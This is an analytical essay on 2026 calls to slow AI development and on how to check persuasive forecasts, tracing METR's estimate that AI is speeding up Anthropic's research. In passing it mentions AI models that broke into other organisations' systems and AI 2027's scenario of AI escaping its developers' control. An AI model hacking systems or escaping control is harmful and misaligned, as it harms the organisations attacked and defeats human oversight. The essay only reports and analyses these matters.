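*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turned to legislation. It called for compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and powers to pace development. Amodei still called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next, and said that Anthropic had delayed training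 its next model by six weeks.

The wait of 60 to 90 days per model looks short compared with the "extra year or two" he had hoped in September to gain for safety research. Gaining one year would take four to six generations of models, and companies could keep working with the previous model during each wait. The wait alone is closer to a safety check than a slowdown, though his other proposals for pacing might add more time.

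In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2040, argued that Dario had asked for far too little. Lifland argued that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the United States would need an international agreement because its lead over China is much shorter than that. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious. If China refuses a deal, he wants the United States to resume as slowly as it safely can.

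Most other company leaders backed Amodei's general direction. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours in September, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also supported it. On the day of the second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The same day, Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control.

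The White House was hostile, and Trump blamed "negative forces" for the calls to slow down. The most persistent critic was David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks thought companies should be liable for harm under product liability law, without a system of government approval. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the alarm was "becoming a panic". In November he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would get rules that only they could afford to follow.

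Sacks has a point that the costs would weigh more heavily on small companies. If evaluators and audits cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of the $20 billion that OpenAI was earning annually at the end of 2025, but two-thirds of the income of a company that earns $30 million. Congress could exempt small developers, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter, so an exemption would leave some of the danger in place. This makes the law hard to design, but it is weak evidence of why Amodei wants one.

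Amodei's motives are also open to question because a company in the lead may gain if everyone slows down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wanted regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Amodei partly answered them in November by asking for legally binding rules. His financial interest is still a good reason for others to write the detailed rules, but it does not show that the risk is small. Lifland's group, which sells no AI models, wants much stricter measures.

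### Did the texts change minds, or did the attack?

The attack meets most of DeLeo and colleagues' conditions for a potential focusing event. It was sudden and rare, and policymakers and the public learned of it at the same time. It did little direct damage and Sputnik did none, but people responded to both because of what they seemed to show about the future.

The order of events suggests that the attack, rather than any document, changed the company leaders' views. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it made OpenAI pause training. In an interview soon afterwards, he said companies might have to pace development so that society could "harden". Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted society to harden, but thought it could do so without slowing AI. Amodei named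 the attack as a reason for changing his mind but did not name any document, though he took the title of his piece from the employees' letter and linked to it.

In March 2023, an earlier letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months, and none of the leading companies did. Amodei wrote in 2026 that slowing down had "made little sense back then", because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. The later texts persuaded some of the same people after the models and the accidents had changed, which suggests that those changes mattered more than new arguments for slowing down.

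But the attack does not explain everything that companies agreed to. In his reply to Amodei's first essay, quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman said that pacing had been "a primary topic" at OpenAI "in recent weeks", so his view of pacing had moved before he read the essay. He then called giving evaluators employee-like access "a great idea" and added, "we will do the same". Here a named reader adopted a specific proposal on the day it appeared, which is better evidence of influence than exists for any of the other AI documents from 2025 or 2026.

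That proposal also reached the White House in a weaker form. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, but Trump called the accord only "morally binding". Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility. The essay probably affected the accord's contents more than the decision to hold a signing, because an administration that wanted to avoid regulation might have asked for a voluntary promise after the attack anyway.

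There were other causes. Hallas (2026) credits the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, with starting the September debate in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. By late October, lawmakers and White House officials were losing patience with AI leaders, Curi (2026) found in *Washington's message to AI execs*. More essays from those leaders may therefore not help.

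Nobody can yet tell how much either the attack or the texts changed public opinion. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 thought it very important for the government to keep it under human control. Hendrix compared five national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 per cent said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But each pollster asked a different question, so the figures cannot show whether opinion shifted after July. Showing that would require polls that asked the same question in the same way before and after the attack.

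It is also too early to judge how the slowdown documents will affect the law. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement, and by early December his second essay was only days old. If Congress eventually passes a general requirement for safety testing, the attack would be enough to explain it, but a required wait of 60 to 90 days between models would be much stronger evidence of Amodei's influence.

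## Why do such documents persuade?

Accuracy alone does not explain which documents persuaded their readers. Franck's group correctly predicted a nuclear arms race but did not change policy, while many Americans believed in a missile gap that did not exist. Experiments and historical cases suggest that vivid detail, a confident tone, secret evidence, a powerful sponsor, a ready plan and a near deadline also help persuade readers. But a document can have all of these and still be right, so its readers may have been persuaded by a good argument.

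### Detail

In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone, but 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together.

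These answers violate the conjunction rule, which is that two events cannot be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

An invasion followed by a break in relations cannot be more likely than a break for any reason, because the second possibility includes the first. Yet adding the invasion to the scenario more than tripled the forecasters' estimates, apparently because it gave them a believable reason for the break.

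A scenario can seem more likely than it is when each of its steps is convincing. Suppose a story has five steps, and each is 80 per cent likely if the ones before it have happened. A reader may feel about 80 per cent sure of the ending, but the chance that all five steps happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

An author can fairly reply that the story illustrates one path among many. In AI 2027, for instance, AI could escape its developers' control even if Chinese spies never stole a model. If the five-step story has a 33 per cent chance, and there is a 30 per cent chance of reaching the same ending by some other route when it fails, the ending has a probability of about 53 per cent. An unlikely story can therefore have a likely ending, but much of the probability then comes from routes that the author has not described, and a vivid account of one route is not evidence for the others. Tversky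 and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for showing that an outcome was feasible, but they also warned that people who used them to judge probability would underrate outcomes that could come about in many ways.

The Istanbul forecasters may have been reasoning sensibly. Each saw only one of the two questions, so none contradicted themselves, and the mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a real danger that the first had overlooked. If so, the scenario persuaded them by giving them a good argument. But that cannot explain all of Tversky and Kahneman's results. They also asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55. The students saw both answers, so neither could have reminded them of anything new, yet 58 per cent chose the second.

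The psychologist Philip Tetlock later tested whether imagining scenarios improved experts' judgement. He asked political experts to think through various ways in which Canada might break up (Econlib, 2006). Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent. Afterwards they added up to 158 per cent, so a 40 per cent estimate would have to fall to about 25 per cent to bring the total back to 100. The exercise also raised their estimates for things that did not happen. The experts had become more willing to believe everything, and the most open-minded and knowledgeable were the worst affected.

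Other researchers have replicated the basic conjunction effect, though not in every form. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, tested 1,032 people with two character sketches. One was of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. On average, one group estimated that about 10 of 100 people like her were bank tellers, while another estimated that about 19 were bank tellers and feminists. But a similar sketch of a man, James, produced no effect, so the result depends partly on the story. It also depends on the wording. In *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, a clearer version of the Linda question cut the share of people who made the error from 64 to 39 per cent. Chandrashekar and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with the forecasters, the one closest to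 a strategy document.

### Confidence

Tetlock is better known for a study in which about 280 experts made some 28,000 predictions about politics and economics over many years. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, report that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. (They did clearly beat a group of undergraduates, as Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, points out.)

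The experts' accuracy depended most on how they thought. Tetlock called some of them "hedgehogs" because they explained most things with one big idea. They were more likely to call an outcome certain or impossible, and they did worse than random guessing. "Foxes" drew on many ideas, doubted themselves more, and did slightly better than chance.

Famous experts tended to be less accurate, though Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* describes the correlation as mild. They were also more overconfident than their obscure colleagues, according to a passage from Tetlock's book quoted in Menand's *Everybody's an Expert*. In Knowledge at Wharton's interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock blamed the way the media choose their guests. He thought a producer would obviously pick an expert who is sure that Saudi Arabia faces a fundamentalist coup over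 one who thinks the country will probably stay much as it is.

This explanation is plausible, but Tetlock measured how accurate experts were, not how many people they persuaded. Fame may also make experts overconfident, rather than the reverse. And the link between fame and accuracy comes from one study, though a very large one.

Readers have some reason to be influenced by confidence. When Tetlock's experts were 90 per cent sure of something, it happened about 70 per cent of the time, so a reader would have done better to discount their confidence than to accept it in full or ignore it. It is harder to know how much to discount a particular author, because hedgehogs also make a disproportionate share of the most spectacular correct predictions, as Tetlock told WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. A reader who knows an author only for one famous success can easily overrate the next forecast.

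Officials have believed that a confident tone persuades readers. Acheson wanted NSC-68 to "bludgeon" the top of the government into a decision, but Truman, its most important reader, cut the defence budget despite the paper's confident tone.

### Secret evidence and official standing

Researchers can best separate the effect of a label from the quality of an argument by changing only the label. *The Secrecy Heuristic* reports three experiments on how people judge secret information about foreign policy. Schneier's *Secret Information Is More Trusted* quotes the researchers' account of one, which used two real government papers from 1995 that took opposite sides on whether the United States should stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers chose one paper at random and told readers that it had once been classified. Most readers thought that whichever paper had this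 label was more accurate and better reasoned.

The quality of the argument cannot explain this result, since either paper could get the label. But all three experiments come from one team, and secrecy does not always help. Nyhan (2021) found that complete government documents reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, but documents with parts blacked out had less effect or none. Secrecy may impress readers who trust the government and put off those who already suspect it of hiding something. In Tetlock's study, access to classified information did not distinguish the better forecasters from the worse ones.

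The best-known study of secrecy in a real debate is *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), in which the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann examines why open argument did not expose the weak case for invading Iraq in 2003. He looks for four signs of threat inflation: claims that disinterested experts would not find plausible, worst-case claims about several unrelated matters at once, a lower standard of proof for alarming evidence, and circular reasoning. He finds all four in the George W. Bush administration's case. For example, officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and cited the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

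The Bush administration controlled which secrets the public saw. Shortly before Congress voted in October 2002 to authorise force, the administration released part of an intelligence estimate on Iraq but withheld forty caveats and dissents. In one dissent, the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that Iraq had not bought certain aluminium tubes for nuclear use, though the tubes were a central piece of evidence for a nuclear programme. The government did not declassify the dissents until July 2003, four months after the invasion began. Until then, outside critics could not quote them, and dissenting analysts could only leak their views.

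Official standing gave the administration a second advantage. Newspapers routinely reported its claims, so critics spent their time answering each one and had little chance to make their own case. In a December 2002 poll, Americans said by 52 to 36 per cent that they would trust the administration over international inspectors. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings on Iraq between July and October, and Kaufmann found that none questioned what officials said about Saddam's intentions or the nuclear threat.

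The White House also changed the question under debate. Until 2002 most experts had asked whether the United States could contain an aggressive regional power, and thought it could. Officials now asked whether Saddam would attack Americans directly, perhaps through terrorists. Few people had settled views on this, and a politician who doubted that he would attack risked looking soft on an enemy. Supporters of containment could therefore come to favour war without deciding that they had been wrong about containment.

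Some of the case looked good at the time. Iraq had once had chemical weapons and had obstructed inspectors for years, and many experts thought it probably still had chemical or biological programmes. They were wrong, but people could believe this without being swayed by secrecy or official standing. The nuclear claims, and the claim that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda, were much weaker. Kaufmann argues that the information needed to refute nearly all of the administration's claims was available before the war.

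Kaufmann also describes an advocate whose influence did not depend on holding office. In a 2002 book, the analyst Kenneth Pollack argued that Saddam was too reckless to deter, and he won over many moderates and liberals who distrusted Bush. At least ten members of Congress cited him in hearings. Pollack based his view mainly on seven decisions, but Kaufmann examined them and found that most did not support it at all. Pollack's readers probably thought he had a good argument, but few could check his history of Iraqi foreign policy.

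Scholars still disagree about why the campaign for war succeeded. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) rejects two explanations, presidential power and public fear after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, argues that a case for war works only if it fits what the public already believes about threats and the use of force. Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* emphasises interest groups, because an alarming policy greatly benefits a few organisations and spreads its costs thinly over everyone else. A collection of studies co-edited by Trevor Thrall compares four schools of explanation and finds no consensus. Kaufmann warns against predicting the future from a single case, and in this case secrecy, official standing and public fear were all present.

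### A powerful sponsor

In January 1998 Donald Rumsfeld, Paul Wolfowitz and 16 others wrote to President Clinton about Iraq. None of them could set policy at the time, and according to Kaufmann the most they got was $97 million from Congress for an Iraqi exile group. When the United States invaded Iraq five years later, Rumsfeld was Secretary of Defense and Wolfowitz was his deputy.

Having sponsors in office seems to have made the difference, but the attacks of September 2001 had happened in between. The dates help a little to separate the two causes. Kaufmann thinks that senior officials wanted to overthrow Saddam from early 2001, yet for months there was no public campaign, and in February Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, still said that Iraq could be contained. So having sponsors in office was not enough. The shock of the attacks was not enough either, since public support for an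 invasion reached 74 per cent in November 2001 but had fallen to about 50 per cent by August 2002. It then rose to 66 per cent by March 2003, while the administration was campaigning for war. This suggests that both the sponsors and the shock contributed, though support may also have risen because war seemed to be coming anyway.

The earlier cases are just as hard to interpret. Forrestal made Kennan's telegram required reading for thousands of officers, and Acheson protected NSC-68 from its critics, whereas the Franck Report reached Stimson's office with a hostile cover note. But sponsors tend to promote documents that support what they already want. Forrestal may have spread the telegram because it was unusually good, because he agreed with it, or both. A fairer test of sponsorship would compare similar documents, some of which found sponsors by chance and some of which did not, but such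 cases are rare.

### Ready plans and near deadlines

In Kingdon's model, officials in a hurry take up a plan that already exists. With Iraq the order was almost reversed, because officials had already chosen the policy and were looking for the most persuasive reason for it. Wolfowitz said in May 2003 that they had settled on weapons of mass destruction as "the one issue that everyone could agree on".

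Readers may take a workable plan as evidence that a threat is real, because a danger with a costed remedy looks like something that experts have already studied. The plan does not show that the threat exists, although it is a good reason to act if the threat is real. Even a costed plan can fail to persuade, as when Eisenhower turned down most of the Gaither panel's programme.

Deadlines make it seem risky to wait for better evidence. Nitze's group chose 1954 as its deadline, the Gaither panel warned about the next two years, and Aschenbrenner expected AGI by about 2027. In February 2003, Powell told the United Nations that leaving Saddam with weapons of mass destruction "for a few more months or years is not an ...".

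Some deadlines are real. Frisch and Peierls, for example, had good reason to think Britain could not wait for proof of a German bomb. So a reader who accepts a deadline may be persuaded by a good argument about timing.

The evidence on sponsors, plans and deadlines comes from case studies like these, not from experiments. The Iraq case does show, however, that a deadline can stop governments from fully checking a claim before they act on it. On 7 March 2003 Hans Blix, the chief United Nations weapons inspector, reported that his teams had found no banned weapons apart from some short-range missiles, that Iraq was now cooperating actively, and that completing its disarmament would take months, not years. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

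## How should a persuasive AI strategy document be checked?

A reader can check most strategy documents in an afternoon by sorting the claims, tracing the main numbers and finding the step the conclusion depends on most. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and experiments support some parts better than others. The AI Futures Project's update of 10 November 2026 is a good document to try it on. In it, the group, which also wrote AI 2027, forecast superhuman AI researchers during 2027. There is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but the forecast date depends on the size of the speed-up, and much of the evidence on that is secret.

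### The procedure

1. List the claims by kind: capability, dated forecast, intention, consequence and remedy.
2. Mark each one as measured, modelled or asserted. A modelled claim is calculated from measurements and assumptions. An asserted claim rests on the author's judgement.
3. Trace each key number to its source, and write down the range and conditions given there. Many readers of the missile estimates and the Rumsfeld report went wrong because someone had dropped a condition.
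4. Find the step on which the conclusion most depends. Change one assumption at a time and see which change moves the conclusion furthest.
5. Ask what would refute the main claims, and by when. If nothing could, treat them as warnings about what is possible.
6. Note what the author, and the author's sources, would gain if readers believed them. An interest is a reason to check harder, but it does not make a claim false.
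7. Grade the remedy apart from the threat.
8. Write down a probability for each main forecast and a date to look again.

A reader with only an hour should spend it on steps 3 and 4.

### Which of these methods have researchers tested?

Intelligence agencies teach a more formal version of step 5, called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the possible explanations, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The experimental results are disappointing. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) found that the method reduced people's bias towards their first idea only if they had no experience of intelligence work. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that analysts who had just learned the method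 were slightly less accurate than colleagues who had not.

Simple arithmetic helped much more. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the error by 61 per cent. Listing rival explanations is still a good way to notice one that the author left out, but asking several readers to write down a probability and averaging their answers is a better-tested method.

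Good evidence also supports expressing probabilities in numbers instead of words. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to broad categories such as "likely". Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions had contained information.

Numbers also make it possible to score forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 65 per cent chance and another gives it 35 per cent. If it happens, the first scores (1 − 0.65)², or about 0.12, and the second scores (1 − 0.35)², or about 0.42. Anyone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The score is informative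 only as an average over many forecasts, because events with a 35 per cent chance happen often.

In the same series of tournaments, about an hour's training in probability improved people's Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent, as Chang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016). Most of the questions had clear answers within about a year. Nobody knows how well the training carries over to questions with no close precedent, such as when AI will surpass the best researchers.

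### How often do published AI forecasts come true?

The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and its authors grade them a year later. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, they counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, a success rate of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent with half credit for the partial hits. They did better at predicting what AI companies would do than at predicting geopolitics or investment, but they made only four forecasts in each of the last two groups, so the difference could be chance. Most of their misses were errors of timing. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become part of the trade war within a year, but that didn't happen until about 2022.

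The authors grade their own forecasts and deliberately choose unusual events, so their record is only a rough guide. Based on it, a reader might start by giving a specific one-year forecast by well-informed people about even odds, and doubt its date more than its direction.

Epoch AI reports on a survey in which 421 people, most with some experience in AI, made forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast for the best model's score on a very hard mathematics test was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. But respondents expected three leading companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later,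 so forecasting test scores well does not show who is right about when human-level AI will arrive.

### What the November update claims

In August, Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, the earliest forecast on his team. By November, the whole team thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They define its arrival roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI systems and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

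| Kind of claim | What the team claims | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be | Modelled, from METR's estimate |
| Dated forecast | A superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 | Modelled, then adjusted by judgement |
| Dated forecast | A 35 to 65 per cent chance, before 2028, of AI that beats top experts at virtually every task | Modelled, then adjusted by judgement |
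| Intention | Companies are not on track to make such a researcher share human aims | Asserted |
| Consequence | China could probably steal the method for training it | Asserted |
| Remedy | An industry-wide pause, then an international agreement | Asserted |

None of these claims is a direct measurement. The team said METR's report influenced them most, so METR's number is the one to trace. They also published only five days after METR and warned that their modelling might contain mistakes.

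### How "twice as fast" becomes 1.7

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 people. Their main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the ratio was 1.4.

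METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

Two calculations give the team's figure of 1.7 after rounding. The first credits AI with 80 per cent of a doubling. Because speed-ups multiply, this means raising 2 to the power of 0.8, which gives 1.74. The second takes 80 per cent of the 90 per cent increase in test scores, which gives a 72 per cent increase, or a factor of 1.72.

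The table applies the first calculation to METR's whole range and then shows how much faster the research itself would have to be. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so better algorithms must have. If algorithms normally provide half of all progress, as Aschenbrenner assumed, algorithmic progress has to speed up by more than total progress does. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds a further step because researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms.

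| Overall pace | Pace due to AI alone | Speed-up in algorithms needed | Speed-up in researchers' work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1.4 (all companies) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 14.6 |

The team's claim that AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario depends heavily on which value in METR's range is correct. METR's central estimate implies that AI makes research on algorithms 2.5 times as fast, ahead of the scenario's 1.9 for the end of 2026. The bottom of the range implies 1.5, the scenario's figure for early 2026, which would put the speedup most of a year behind the scenario.

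The 80 per cent figure is also uncertain. METR was more confident that AI caused most of the acceleration than that it caused any particular share. The 1.7 figure would fall to 1.4 if AI caused half of a doubling, and rise to 2 if AI caused all of it.

### Six methods, mostly one company's data

The team used several methods to turn the speed-up into a date, and got results from February 2027 to mid-2028, mostly in 2027. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because most of the methods start from METR's estimate, Anthropic's internal figures or what Anthropic's staff say about their own work. If Anthropic's progress is unusual, or if its staff overrate AI's help, most of the dates are wrong for the same reason.

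The team got the earliest date by running its existing forecasting model many times and keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In August, a speed-up that large had less than a 4 per cent chance even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive. Keeping only those runs treats the 1.7 as known, though METR was unsure of it. Suppose a reader starts from 4 per cent and thinks METR's findings are ten times as likely if the speed-up is that large. The reader's estimate should then rise to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.96), or about 29 per cent, which is still far from certainty.

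The team can reply that the model was wrong, not METR, and they examine where the model might have failed. But a model that has just failed badly is not a good source for a date three months away. The team seems to have given it limited weight, since their own forecasts allow for the whole of 2027.

### What readers cannot see

METR states at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could describe some of what it had seen in general terms, and added that much of the hidden evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations".

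Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the project, points out that the redacted parts include the reasons for thinking AI is the main cause. The forecast depends heavily on that judgement, and outsiders can check it less than any other part. METR's opinion is still testimony from competent people who saw the data, but it should count for no more than that, because readers tend to trust secret evidence more than it deserves.

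The organizations involved have different interests. Anthropic might like investors to think that it is pulling ahead. However, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic told the public in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, but conceded in a private version of the same report that this was plausible. METR took no payment, but it wants companies to keep giving it access. The AI Futures Project sells no AI, but it campaigns for a slowdown and would look better if AI 2027 came true.

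Outsiders have also looked for other explanations in the public data. After METR's report, the blogger nostalgebraist noted in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic benefited from this training later. Epoch AI also found that reasoning models seemed to have caused an acceleration on three of the four measures it examined.

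If nostalgebraist is right, the doubling was a single gain from a new technique and gives little reason to expect further acceleration. METR agrees that other factors probably influenced the change in late 2025, but thinks AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued. The public scores are not enough to show which view is right. A LessWrong user redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that the scores also fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, which is still a lasting speed-up but a smaller one.

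### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but later had second thoughts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that people have changed their minds too quickly.

Much of the argument is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff used emoji to report their speed-up, and by October the answers reached 12 times. This is close to the speed-up of about 10 times that Cotra estimates is needed to double progress, allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra's figure is the speed-up that METR's central estimate would require, not a second measurement of how fast staff work. At the bottom of METR's range, the required speed-up is only about 2.2 times, as the table above shows.

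Tadepalli thinks even a speed-up of 7 times is absurd, because Anthropic would then rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best AI models. This fits a rule that doubling everyone's speed is worth as much as quadrupling the staff. Seven squared is 49, so losing the AI would be like keeping only one researcher in 49. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40 per cent of their headcount to keep the latest AI. By the same rule, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

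This is a strong objection to the polls, but the comparison is not quite fair. OpenAI asked its staff to compare the latest models with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so their answers leave out GPT-5.2's own contribution. Anthropic may also be further ahead in using AI for research.

There are other reasons to distrust people's reports of their own speed. In an experiment by METR (2025), experienced programmers using the far weaker AI tools of early 2025 took 19 per cent longer with them but believed they were faster. People may also count time saved on work that they would not otherwise have done. If a researcher builds a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, that saves a week only if the dashboard was worth a week's work.

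Less subjective evidence suggests a figure in between. In July, METR (2026) based its estimate on an eightfold increase in the code Anthropic's researchers produced. If coding took half their time before AI, and the new code is as good as the old, they work about 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as fast overall. That is well below 12, but enough for a total speed-up near the lower end of METR's range.

Tadepalli also notes that METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive would naturally give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if this grew at twice its usual rate, it could alone speed up progress by a factor of 1.24. Dividing the total speed-up of 2 by 1.24 still leaves 1.6 for AI and everything else, so on these figures the objection matters less than it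 first seems. However, Tadepalli expects AI and the extra computing power for experiments to be about equally important, which would put AI's part at about 1.4.

The recovery of Google DeepMind is weaker evidence. Its new Gemini models did very well on benchmarks, and Tadepalli asks how it could have caught up if better internal AI gave its rivals a decisive advantage. But a company can catch up for a while by other means, such as spending more, and outsiders don't know how its unreleased models compare with those of its rivals.

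Finally, Tadepalli argues that faster AI research need not quickly lead to AI that beats experts in every field, because progress elsewhere may depend on collecting data about the world. METR's report does not bear on this point. The team partly allows for it in its own estimates, calling a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 likely but giving AI that beats top experts at nearly everything a 35 to 65 per cent chance.

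### The case for the forecast

METR's staff saw the hidden evidence and still concluded that the pace had about doubled. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they also found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. The team adds that the forecast does not need further acceleration, because progress at the recent rate would produce a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027.

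Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that if AI labour has already doubled the pace of progress, computing power cannot limit research as strictly as some economists had claimed. They had argued that faster researchers would hardly help because they would have to wait for computing power. A shortage could still slow progress later. Davidson adds that people who doubt AI's contribution need another explanation for the acceleration, and the most likely one is that research effort now yields more than it did. That would also make rapid progress after full automation more likely.

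However, all this concerns tasks with clear goals. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts of how long a task AI can complete with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. Estimates extrapolated from test scores were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. A superhuman researcher would have to choose good problems and manage untidy projects, and the test scores are weak evidence of either ability.

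### What a careful reader may conclude

AI is probably speeding up progress at Anthropic, by somewhere between 1.2 and 2.4 times if METR's range and its 80 per cent are roughly right. The public evidence fits the lower half of that range at least as well as the upper half. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is therefore a serious possibility, but calling it likely is hard to justify from public evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability a little under 50 per cent. Someone who finds Tadepalli more convincing might say 15 per cent.

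The forecast's strength is that it can be refuted, and the team's definition suggests a way to track it before the deadline. By that definition, a superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather give up all its human researchers than its AI. OpenAI's staff were willing to give up 40 per cent of their human researchers. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI both asked staff in June 2027 what share they would give up to avoid losing AI entirely. If the median answer was still about half, a superhuman researcher by December would look improbable, whereas if it was 90 per cent, the team would look right.

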